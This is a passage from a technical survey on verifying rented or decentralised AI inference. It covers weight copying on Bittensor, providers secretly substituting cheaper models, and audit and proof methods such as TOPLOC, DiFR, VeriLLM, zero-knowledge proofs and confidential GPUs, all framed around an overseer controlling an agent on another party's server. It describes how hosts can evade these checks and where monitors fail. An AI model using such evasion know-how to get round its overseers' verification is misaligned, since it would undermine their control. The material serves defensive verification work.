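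Commit-reveal fails on subnets where the ranking of miners barely changes, because yesterday's scores are nearly as good as today's. Bittensor's guide says that "nothing can prevent weight copying" in that case, and advises subnet creators to design tasks that force miners to keep improving. That advice may suit a contest between models, but it is harder to follow for a service such as storage or plain inference, where a customer wants the same reliable result every day.

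Opentensor also suggested mixing in occasional test outputs whose correct score the network already knows, but left this for future work. If a test appears with probability *p*, the penalty for failing it should be on the order of 1/*p*, much like the fines in the Brown University model. Where no correct score exists, as with generated images, Opentensor proposed paying two validators more when they agree about the same miner than when their scores for different miners match. Validators who give every miner the same score would then gain nothing from agreeing.

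### Stake, performance and pay on Bittensor

Lui and Sun, who work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, examined how the network had paid people in practice. They collected 6.66 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets (accounts) in all 64 subnets. For each subnet they calculated the correlations between stake, performance and reward, where 1 means that two quantities rise in perfect proportion and 0 means no such relation.

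| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that wealth determines pay far more than quality does. The miners' column is more striking than the validators', because the network is supposed to reward validators for their stake and miners for their work. However, the correlation doesn't prove that miners bought their rewards. Lui and Sun's payment formula includes the stake of the validators who score a miner, but not the miner's own stake. Miners that earned a lot and left their earnings staked would produce the same pattern.

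The performance measure also has a weakness. It rates miners by a trust score that validators assign, and validators by how closely they match the consensus, which they can maximise by copying. The data therefore can't show how many validators copied, or whether highly rated miners did good work.

In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake, and in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority. Since validators with half of the stake set the ceilings, a few wallets could decide what counted as good work. Lui and Sun calculated that capping each wallet's effective stake at the 88th percentile would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. However, a rich participant could evade the cap by using false identities to spread its stake over many wallets. These figures predate an upgrade on 13 February 2025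 that changed how the network values subnets, so current figures may differ.

### Models sold under another name

Most customers use a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets their program send text and receive an answer. They pay by the amount of text and can't see the machine running the model, so the provider can run a different model from the one it advertises. This is called model substitution. The provider might use a smaller model from the same family or a quantized version, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory the weights need. Even if the substitute performs well, an agent's overseer has a problem, because safety tests on the advertised model may not hold for the substitute.

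The clearest reported cases come from unofficial resellers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey, *Real Money, Fake Models*, in which a service sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 gave answers that matched GLM-4-9B, a small model from a different developer. About 45.8% of the services surveyed failed this kind of check.

Subtler substitutions are much harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the main auditing methods against a provider trying to avoid detection. The researchers first trained classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit quantized versions, using 10,000 training answers from each version. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell unrelated models apart with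 about 98% accuracy, and large from small models in one family with about 80%. Quantization changes each weight only slightly, so the style and content of ordinary answers hardly change.

Asking a model to identify itself did not help much. Models could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A provider can also instruct a model to give another name.

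Standard exams were no better at exposing quantized models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, with 33.2% against 29.6%. Exams can reveal a much weaker model, but a provider that recognises well-known questions can send only those to the real model.

Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares two collections of answers. It counts how often two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position, and checks whether answers from the same source agree more often than answers from different sources. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the two collections together and recalculates to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. For smaller models, the test detected a complete switch to the 8-bit version less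 than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but only when the provider used the 8-bit version for most of the traffic. When one answer in five came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest provider.

Log probabilities gave the best signal. They measure the probability the model assigned to each token, and they shift with small changes in the weights. But the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and the provider has to disclose the log probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock disclosed none. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method could reliably catch a determined provider.

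### Asking for random numbers

Zhang and colleagues have since improved considerably on this with IRIS, a method that needs only the text of the answers. The auditor asks a model for something random, such as a few digits. Language models are bad at randomness, and each has its own biases, such as producing certain digits too often or repeating digits too rarely. The auditor collects samples from a trusted source of the advertised model and from likely substitutes, trains a classifier on 179 features of the samples, and then scores each answer from the suspect service by how unusual it would be for the advertised model.

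A single answer is weak evidence, but evidence from separate queries adds up quickly. Among 17 commercial models, the classifier named the right one 68% of the time after one query and 98% after 32. Eight queries distinguished an advertised model from a full substitute almost perfectly. Making each answer longer helped less reliably than asking again. The auditor uses a small trial to predict how many queries a given comparison needs, then fixes that number before contacting the suspect host, so that the auditor can't keep asking until something odd turns up.

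Mixed traffic takes far more queries. Suppose the provider sends a share *f* of requests to a substitute, and a share *t* of the substitute's answers are ones that the advertised model would never give. The chance that an auditor sees no such answer in *m* queries is

(1 − *ft*)^*m*

which is Sarmenta's formula for spot checks in another setting. If *t* is 50% and the provider substitutes 10% of requests, 59 queries give a 95% chance of catching it. At 5% substitution the auditor needs 119, about twice as many.

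In practice, the advertised model also gives some odd answers, so one odd answer doesn't prove substitution. The auditor has to show that the rate of odd answers has risen. If 5% of the advertised model's own answers look suspicious and the auditor accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, the same 95% chance of detection takes roughly 350 queries at 10% substitution and 1,200 at 5%, about three and a half times as many.

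Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by mixing real answers from pairs of commercial models and running audits of 80 queries.

| Share of requests substituted | Audits that raised the alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

These averages cover only 218 of the 272 pairings. In the other 54, the two models were too hard to tell apart at this number of queries, often because they were closely related, such as two sizes of Qwen3 or two members of the GPT-4 series. A closely related model is also a natural choice for a provider that wants a cheap substitute. The audit reliably caught 30% substitution in only about half of all 272 pairings.

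False alarms were rare on average, but for one pairing the audit wrongly flagged an honest service more than half the time, and a stricter version of the test still did so 39% of the time. Auditors can reduce false alarms by collecting thousands of reference answers in advance, though this costs more. Zhang and colleagues also cite work showing that a weaker model can learn to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

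### Honest differences and hosts with reputations

Zhang and colleagues built all of the mixed services in these tests themselves. When they compared real companies serving the same openly available model, their method detected a difference in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantization and to kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on a GPU. A company that chooses its kernels for speed and openly states its precision has not deceived anyone.

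Cai and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They set two models to choose the most likely token at every step, which should remove all randomness, and sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the models. The answers never matched exactly. They also note that the statistical test can show a large distance for a reputable provider such as Together.ai, which they take as a sign that the test is unreliable rather than as evidence of fraud.

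A detected difference therefore proves cheating only if it is larger than honest configurations produce and contradicts something the provider promised. The service sold as GPT-5 meets both conditions if the fingerprint was right, because changing the kernel can't turn one developer's model into another's. An 8-bit version sold under the model's plain name is less clear, because customers and providers may disagree about whether the name implies full precision.

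Most of the documented cheats were anonymous GPU suppliers, crypto wallets and unofficial resellers, which had little reputation to lose. Their behaviour is poor evidence of how a large cloud company would act, because it has far more to lose if caught. But the audits don't show that large companies are honest either. By the figures above, a provider that diverted 10% of its traffic to a distinguishable substitute would pass a single 80-query audit about 70% of the time.

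A well-known provider has many customers, who can share their audit results. If ten customers each ran an independent audit with a 30% chance of catching a cheating provider, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. But at the average false-alarm rate of 1.7%, ten audits of an honest provider would also produce at least one accusation about 16% of the time, and both the cheating and the honest provider could blame their kernels. To settle the dispute, a customer would need evidence from inside the computation, such as activation commitments, which are short fingerprints of a model's internal values that the host records during inference.

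## Can a host be made to prove which model ran?

An overseer who has a model's weights could check a host by running the same prompt on another machine and comparing the answers. This doesn't work well with ordinary software, because two runs of the same model on the same prompt often produce different text. Researchers have instead tried comparing the model's internal values within a tolerance, having a referee settle disagreements between hosts, and attaching a mathematical proof to each answer.

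### Why honest runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, the sampler always picks the token with the highest score.

Rounding still causes differences. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, it rounds to 100 both times. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the order in which it adds them depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, other customers' requests can also affect which sub-networks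 a token uses.

These differences matter when two tokens have almost equal scores. A tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then generates every later token from different preceding text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen-3-235B, always choosing the top token, gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of the same prompt. Hashes of the internal values are even less useful for comparison, since any rounding difference changes the hash completely.

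Engineers can make a model's results repeatable on fixed hardware by using kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the load. A verifier with the same chip and software can then check whether its results exactly match the host's. But hosts use many kinds of chips and software, so most checks have to tolerate small differences.

### Fingerprints of internal values

A model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) found in *TOPLOC* that rounding mostly affects the small activations. They recomputed the last layer's activations for the 2,048th token of each answer and compared exponents, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. The exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations, but only 91.5% of all 4,096.

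TOPLOC therefore records only the largest values:

1. Every 32 tokens, the host takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer and notes their positions.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through these 128 points, with position on one axis and value on the other. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. With the number needed to decode the positions, the record takes 258 bytes, whereas the full activations for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B take about 262,000.
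3. The verifier, who needs the weights, feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model and finds the largest activations again.
4. It compares them with the values the polynomial gives. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

The third step takes much less GPU time than writing the answer. A model generating text has to finish each token before starting the next, and the GPU rereads the weights from memory for each one. The verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together in one pass, called prefill. According to Karvonen and colleagues, prefill usually processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. On Llama 2 13B, TOPLOC added 0.26 milliseconds of work per token for the host, and a check took 81 milliseconds.

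Ong and colleagues tested different GPUs and software for the attention layers. At most 28 of the 128 exponents differed between honest runs, while at least 125 differed when the host had used another model. They also added hidden instructions to the prompt. An instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement changed at least 95 exponents, one to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty changed at least 74, and one to praise tacos changed at least 67. The threshold of 38 therefore separated every case correctly.

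Ong and colleagues' claim of 100% accuracy for TOPLOC also covers changes in numerical precision, but the evidence for that is weaker. In their tests, TOPLOC caught every 16-bit run when the verifier used 32 bits, but a host today is more likely to go from 16 bits to 8 or 4. In preliminary tests, they found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs, and they thought the difference might be reliable only if both sides used the same hardware and software. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails on minor changes such as quantization, but they detected 4-bit models by training a classifier on TOPLOC's fingerprints.

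A more basic weakness is that the fingerprint shows only that the real model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A host could have a small model write the answer, then run the large one over it once to get genuine fingerprints at a fraction of the cost. For an agent's overseer, this is worse than poor quality, because a command the host wrote itself would also have a valid fingerprint.

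### Outside contributors in INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, where most of TOPLOC's developers work, used the method in a real project with strangers' machines. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Anyone with a suitable GPU could contribute by downloading the latest weights, generating answers to maths and programming problems, and sending them back with TOPLOC fingerprints. The company's own machines did the training.

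A trusted validator recomputed the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than contributors had generated the answers. Recording the fingerprints slowed contributors by about 1%. The validator could spot-check batches, with a penalty for contributors who failed.

The team also checked for text that another model had written. The large model would assign very low probabilities to many of a small model's tokens, so the validator looked for an unusual cluster of probabilities near zero. To stop contributors from saving work by cutting answers short, the validator accepted an answer only if it reached the maximum length or ended with a stop marker to which the model gave a probability above 10%. Contributors couldn't pick easy problems, because a formula assigned problems based on the contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions, and the validator recomputed the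 assignment.

These checks are suited to catching contributors who cheat to save effort. They reject text that is implausible under the real model, but most prompts have many plausible answers, and a hostile host may need only one of them. INTELLECT-2 also lacked confidentiality by design, since every contributor received the weights.

### Replaying the random choices

DiFR, published in November 2025, leaves the host much less choice. Computers generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can generate the same ones. A common sampler draws a random number *g* for each token, multiplies it by the temperature *T*, adds the result to the token's logit ℓ, and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the weights and the seed can calculate which token *v* the host should have picked. If the host reports token *h* instead, the method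 scores the difference between the totals:

(ℓ_*v* + *T* *g*_*v*) − (ℓ_*h* + *T* *g*_*h*)

Suppose the verifier's total is 4.40 for "no" and 4.39 for "yes". A host that reports "yes" gets a score of 0.01, the gap between the two totals, which rounding could explain. If the total for "yes" is 1.2, the score is 3.2, and rounding is an unlikely explanation. Between honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The host must not choose the seed, or it could generate many answers and keep the one it liked.

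The verifier averages the scores over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested this method, Token-DiFR, on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, using about a million tokens per configuration. It distinguished 4-bit versions from the models the host claimed to run almost perfectly within 300 tokens. When the host reduced only the model's working memory (the KV cache) to 8 bits, detection usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. By comparison, text classifiers trained by Cai and colleagues did no better than chance on 8-bit models.

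The method works best when the verifier uses the same hardware and software as the host. When the researchers pooled honest runs from different GPUs, they could no longer tell from the average score for Qwen3-30B-A3B that a host had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. One widely used software package differed from the others about as much as an 8-bit cache did, and the researchers left it out of their main results for that model. Customers and hosts therefore still have to agree on which differences are acceptable.

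A second version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides know. It detected 4-bit models from two tokens and sent 25% to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints. But it has the same weakness as TOPLOC, because it checks the activations but not what generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions where a lot is at stake.

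The verifier needs the weights in either case, so customers of a closed model cannot do the check. A developer that runs its own model on rented machines already has the weights. Anthropic, for example, could take a sample of the answers Claude produced on Colossus 1 and replay them on hardware it trusts more.

### Paying strangers to verify

TOPLOC and DiFR assume a trusted verifier, but a network of strangers has to recruit its verifiers from among the hosts. These verifiers have a reason to skip the checks, because most answers are honest and a verifier who approves everything will usually be right. Validators on Bittensor copied scores for much the same reason.

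*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make verifiers do the work. The network randomly picks a host and several verifiers, all of which have put down deposits. The verifiers recompute the host's activations by prefill. Each then publishes a Merkle root, a single hash that fixes a whole list of values and later lets its owner reveal any one of them. After the roots are published, the network draws random positions and asks for the values there. A verifier that skipped the work can't supply them and loses its deposit. Host and verifier jobs also look alike, so a machine can't limit its honest work to the times when it is being checked.

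VeriLLM puts the overhead of verification at about 1% of inference. The overhead is low because verifiers use prefill, but the exact figure is uncertain. The paper's formula divides the prompt length by the combined length of the prompt and answer, which gives 1% only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. For Wang and colleagues' test, which used a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, the formula would give 80%. The measured times are a better guide. Inference with a 7-billion-parameter model took 1,278 milliseconds, the verifiers' prefill took 33, and recording the outcome on a blockchain took 15. Verification was 3.5% of the total time, although the paper also gives an average of 0.78%. The verifiers work in parallel, and each one added increases the total computation.

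Wang and colleagues tested the tolerance by comparing activations from Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4 and on an NVIDIA graphics card. The activations matched exactly on 1,240 of 3,584 values, but on only 29 when the host used a quantized version of the model.

The scheme assumes that most verifiers in the network are honest, though a small random group may contain a dishonest majority. If such a group rejects an honest answer, the host can ask for a larger group, and the verifiers who wrongly rejected it then lose their deposits. If the group approves a false answer, the host has no reason to appeal, so the customer depends on an honest verifier to submit a cryptographic proof of the error.

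### Settling a dispute one operation at a time

BOINC's server dealt with disagreements by asking more volunteers to run the same job. In refereed delegation, at least two hosts run the same job, and a referee with little computing power works out which is wrong. Verde, a system from the company Gensyn, applies this idea to machine learning. Wang and colleagues write that it recomputes only the operations where the results differ.

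A run of a model is a long sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications. In the standard form of refereed delegation, each host keeps a hash of its results after every operation. If the final answers match, the referee accepts them. If they differ, the referee asks both hosts for the hash from the halfway point. If those hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. The referee keeps halving the remaining stretch this way. For a million operations, it takes about 20 rounds to find the first one on which the hosts disagree.

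At that point both hosts agree on the input to a single operation but report different outputs. The referee runs that operation to see which output is correct. It never runs the whole model, but it needs a trustworthy hash of the agreed weights and program so that neither host can substitute a different operation.

At least one host must be honest, because the referee acts only on disagreements and won't check a false answer that every host returns. One honest host is enough, even if it is outnumbered, because the referee does the disputed calculation itself instead of counting votes. This is a much weaker condition than the honest majority that BOINC and VeriLLM need.

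Comparing exact hashes brings back the rounding problem. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that refereed delegation requires deterministic computation as well as an honest party with the weights. With ordinary kernels, two honest hosts would soon report different hashes, and the referee would blame one of them for a rounding difference, so the hosts must use software that fixes the order of every calculation.

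Running every job twice at least doubles the cost. In a cheaper variant, the customer provisionally accepts one host's answer, and others re-run the job only if they want to challenge that answer before a deadline. But somebody still has to check often enough to notice cheating, and the answer is not final until the deadline passes. An agent making a payment would have to wait until then or act on an answer that may be wrong.

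### Cryptographic proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier needs neither a second honest host nor a copy of the weights. The host first publishes a commitment that fixes the weights, as a hash would. With each answer, it then sends a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given prompt. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a host cannot in practice construct a valid proof of a false statement. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a provider could use one to show, without revealing its weights, that it had not substituted a smaller model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) adds that such a proof, unlike trusted hardware, does not depend on a chip maker's honesty.

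Zero-knowledge proofs hide a model's weights from the verifier, but the host needs the weights to compute the proof. If SpaceX's machines produced these proofs for Claude, customers would learn nothing about Claude's weights, but the proofs would not stop SpaceX from copying them.

To build a proof, the host writes the computation as equations between whole numbers and encodes them as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if the verifier picks a point at random from *N* possibilities, a false polynomial matches the correct one there with probability at most *d*/*N*. When *N* is very large, a few random points are enough to check billions of multiplications. Solberg calculates that a false proof would pass his Sable system with probability 2^−103.

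Equations of this kind can't describe ordinary rounding that changes from run to run, so the host has to serve a version of the model that uses whole numbers and follows a fixed rule for every rounding step. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions in a collection of Wikipedia text. Whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard exams. The proof applies only to the whole-number version, so an overseer who relies on safety tests should run them on that version.

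### Proving times

Proving has been very slow, but recent systems are much faster for long texts.

| System | Model | Published proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | 803 seconds |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama 2 7B | 2,646 seconds per token |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
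| Sable (2026) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.7 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 58.8 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the hardware and the statements proved differ. Ong and colleagues estimated that zkLLM would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from Llama 2 13B, assuming a separate 986-second proof for every token. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the 986 seconds to a preliminary commitment step. They also treat 803 seconds as the time to produce a proof, while Ong and colleagues gave it as the time to check one. Karvonen and colleagues are more likely to be right about the 803 seconds, because *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured only 2.36 seconds to check a zkLLM proof for the 7B model.

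Sable proves a whole text at once, including every random choice and where the answer stops. Solberg found that a proof on a single GPU took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same tokens. At public GPU prices, this came to 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Because the proofs are not zero-knowledge, each one reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model. Sable therefore suits open models, for which anyone can compute the commitment and confirm that it belongs to the right weights.

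In November 2026, Anthropic announced FlashProve, a provable inference prototype for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that secretly substitute models and attackers who alter answers on the way to the user. FlashProve hides the model's weights, and a computer has checked the mathematical proof that its protocol is secure. The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times inference itself.

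According to Solberg's comparison, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one GPU when it processes 24 texts of 1,024 tokens together. That is roughly nine seconds per text, compared with 58.8 seconds for a single request. By default, each proof certifies only one token, the most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but to a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and the proof still passes if a host cuts an answer short.

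Its commitment can also serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services with closed models, would remove that limit and let a provider change a hidden system prompt without committing to the weights again.

If the model is closed, the proof shows a customer that the committed weights produced the answer, but not what those weights are. Someone the customer trusts, such as an auditor with access to the model, has to confirm that the commitment matches the model that was advertised and tested.

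### Checking only part of the computation

Several recent methods reduce the work of proving by leaving most of the computation unproved. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the host commits to the activations at every boundary between parts of the model, then proves only a sample of the parts. The method covers models from GPT-2 to one with 70 billion parameters.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs far less computation. The host commits to the activations of every layer. The verifier then picks some layers, asks for individual values and their inputs, and recalculates those values from the published weights. In a run of Llama 2 13B that took 10.2 seconds, the commitment and proofs added 98.6 milliseconds for the host, or 0.97% of the run time. The check took the verifier 12 milliseconds, or 0.12%, without a GPU.

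These savings require weaker assumptions. Somebody has to create the system's public parameters from secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. The weights must be public. The verifier also catches only errors in the values it samples. Let *p* be the chance that it checks a particular layer, *r* the share of wrong values in that layer, and *k* the number of values it samples there. The chance of catching the host is then at least

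*p*(1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*)

The chance of catching a host that cheats in one layer is the chance that the verifier checks that layer times the chance that its sample includes a wrong value. This formula is close to Sarmenta's for spot checks. If the verifier checks the layer half the time and samples 50 values, and 5% of the layer's values are wrong, it catches the host about 46% of the time. The verifier must also choose layers partly at random, because a host that could predict the choice would cheat in the others.

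In Baser and colleagues' tests, the method detected 96% of manipulations, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. The two did about equally well on the kind of hidden instructions used in TOPLOC's own tests. The new method's advantage came from attacks that Baser's team designed, such as adding noise to early layers or changing a few words of the prompt.

In the paper *Maverick* (2026), the customer's computer checks the host's matrix multiplications as they arrive. The host does no extra work, and the customer stores 3.3 gigabytes of data for a model whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes. This looks practical for a customer with a good laptop, but someone who has the weights must first prepare the stored data.

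### How the methods compare

| Method | Who must be trusted | What the verifier must hold | Overhead | Can it check closed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR | Whoever repeats the run | Weights and a GPU | About 1% for the host with TOPLOC, plus a prefill for each answer checked | Only if the verifier has them |
| Token-DiFR | Whoever repeats the run | Weights, a GPU and the seed | Nothing for the host, plus a prefill for each answer checked | Only if the verifier has them |
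| VeriLLM | A majority of the network's verifiers | Weights and a GPU | Roughly 1% to 4% | Only by sharing them with the network |
| Refereed delegation (Verde) | One host, and the referee | Hashes of the weights and program | At least one more full run, or a re-run when somebody objects | Only by giving them to several hosts |
| FlashProve | Whoever vouches for the commitment | The commitment | 70 to 95 times inference | Yes |
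| Sable | Nobody, if the weights are public | The commitment | 41 to 50 times inference | No, repeated proofs leak them |
| TensorCommitments | Whoever created the parameters | Public parameters and weights | 0.97% for the host, 0.12% for the verifier | No |

Token-DiFR is probably the best choice for an overseer who has the weights, because it adds almost no work for the host and catches the substitutions that save the most money. Like any check on a sample, it is unlikely to catch a host that falsifies one particular answer. A full proof of that answer would catch the host. An overseer might accept the extra computation when the agent is making a large payment, but probably not for every step the agent takes.

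### Genuine answers to false inputs

All of these methods take the model's input as given. But a host that runs the harness can change a bank balance on a web page before the model reads it. The correct model then runs on false input, and even a full zero-knowledge proof of that run is still valid.

The overseer can compare the input named in the proof with its own records. That would expose a missing instruction, but it wouldn't help with a web page that only the host has seen. Keeping the harness on the overseer's own server and renting only inference solves much of this problem, because the overseer then assembles every input. Attestation is another option, since it can cover the harness as well as the model.

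The proof also covers nothing that happens after the model's output. If the output is a request to send a payment, the proof doesn't show that the host sent it, or that it sent it only once.

An agent can also make bad decisions on an honest host that runs it correctly. In that case, a proof would help the overseer establish that the host had not altered the answer, but the overseer would still have to review the payment to stop it in time.

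## What does a trusted execution environment promise?

Proofs and repeated runs can show that a host computed the right answer, but they don't stop the host from reading the prompts, the weights and the agent's passwords in memory. To prevent that, an overseer must either send it only encrypted data or use a machine that blocks its owner from reading what is in memory.

### Computing on encrypted data

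With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer can add and multiply numbers without decrypting them. A customer encrypts a prompt and sends it to the host, which runs the model on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result. Only the customer has the key, so the host learns the length of the prompt but not its content.

Computing on encrypted data is far too slow for large models. The host can do only a limited series of multiplications on an encrypted number before it has to refresh the number, in a slow step called bootstrapping. It must also approximate functions such as exponentials using additions and multiplications. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B, a small model, on one H100 GPU, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Writing the answer takes much longer. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reported just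 under 100 seconds per token for the same model on a GPU, so a 500-token answer would take almost 14 hours.

These systems also leave the weights exposed. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built an open-source system called Themis for the same model, state that their server holds the weights unencrypted, and they assume that it follows the protocol. Such a system would not help a developer keep a model secret on a rented machine. In principle the developer could encrypt the weights too, but multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one.

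### Inside a confidential virtual machine

A trusted execution environment (TEE) computes on unencrypted data at full speed, while the processor hides that data from the rest of the machine. The most common kind for AI is the confidential virtual machine, which protects an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The host's hypervisor still starts the virtual machine and gives it memory and processor time, but it cannot read the data inside.

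An overseer can send secrets to such a machine after five steps:

1. **Memory encryption.** The processor creates an encryption key for the virtual machine and keeps it inside the chip. It encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to its private memory, so a hypervisor that reads this memory finds only scrambled data. The processor also turns off debugging tools that could reveal or change what the program is doing.
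2. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, the hardware and each layer of software compute hashes of what they load next. The resulting set of hashes is the measurement. Changing one byte of the software changes it.
3. **Attestation.** The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one secret. The chip then signs a statement that contains the measurement, the chip's settings and the new public key. It signs with its attestation key, which the host's software cannot read.
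4. **Verification.** The overseer checks the signature against certificates from the chip maker, which confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine chip. The overseer also checks that the maker has not revoked the certificates, that the measurement is on a list of approved ones, and that the statement includes a random number the overseer has just sent. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old attestation.
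5. **Key release.** If every check passes, the overseer encrypts a secret with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. The host delivers the message but cannot open it.

The public key has to be part of the signed statement. Otherwise the host could pass on a genuine attestation, attach its own public key and collect the secret itself.

Remote attestation fixes two weaknesses of ordinary hashes and signatures. It measures what the machine loaded, not just what is on its disk, and it signs that measurement with a key that stays in the chip.

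### Adding the GPU

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory, so protecting the CPU is not enough. NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how such a GPU joins a confidential virtual machine.

The processor does not let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory, so software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it internally. The host can read the buffer but sees only encrypted data. Each message carries a tag that exposes any change, and both sides keep count of the messages so the host cannot send an old one again.

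The GPU has its own signing key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses this key into the chip during manufacturing and never exposes it to software. The overseer therefore checks evidence from both the processor and the GPU. NVIDIA runs a service that checks this evidence against reference values for unmodified systems. An overseer who uses the service relies on NVIDIA both to make the chip and to check it.

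Models that need several GPUs are harder to protect because the GPUs constantly exchange data. Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts them for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for a whole rack of its newer Rubin chips. In October 2026 NVIDIA also launched a version of its confidential computing for dedicated physical servers. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that this version lets developers of frontier models run sensitive work on other companies' machines, which is Anthropic's situation at Colossus 1.

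### Sending an agent to a stranger's server

Suppose an overseer wants to run an agent on a stranger's server with eight Blackwell GPUs. The model's weights are secret, and the agent needs a database password and a key that authorises payments.

The overseer prepares a disk image containing an operating system, the harness and a program that loads the model. The image contains no secrets, because the host can read it. The overseer records the measurement the image should produce, encrypts the weights and uploads both files to the host. The key to the weights, the password and the payment key stay on a key server in the overseer's office.

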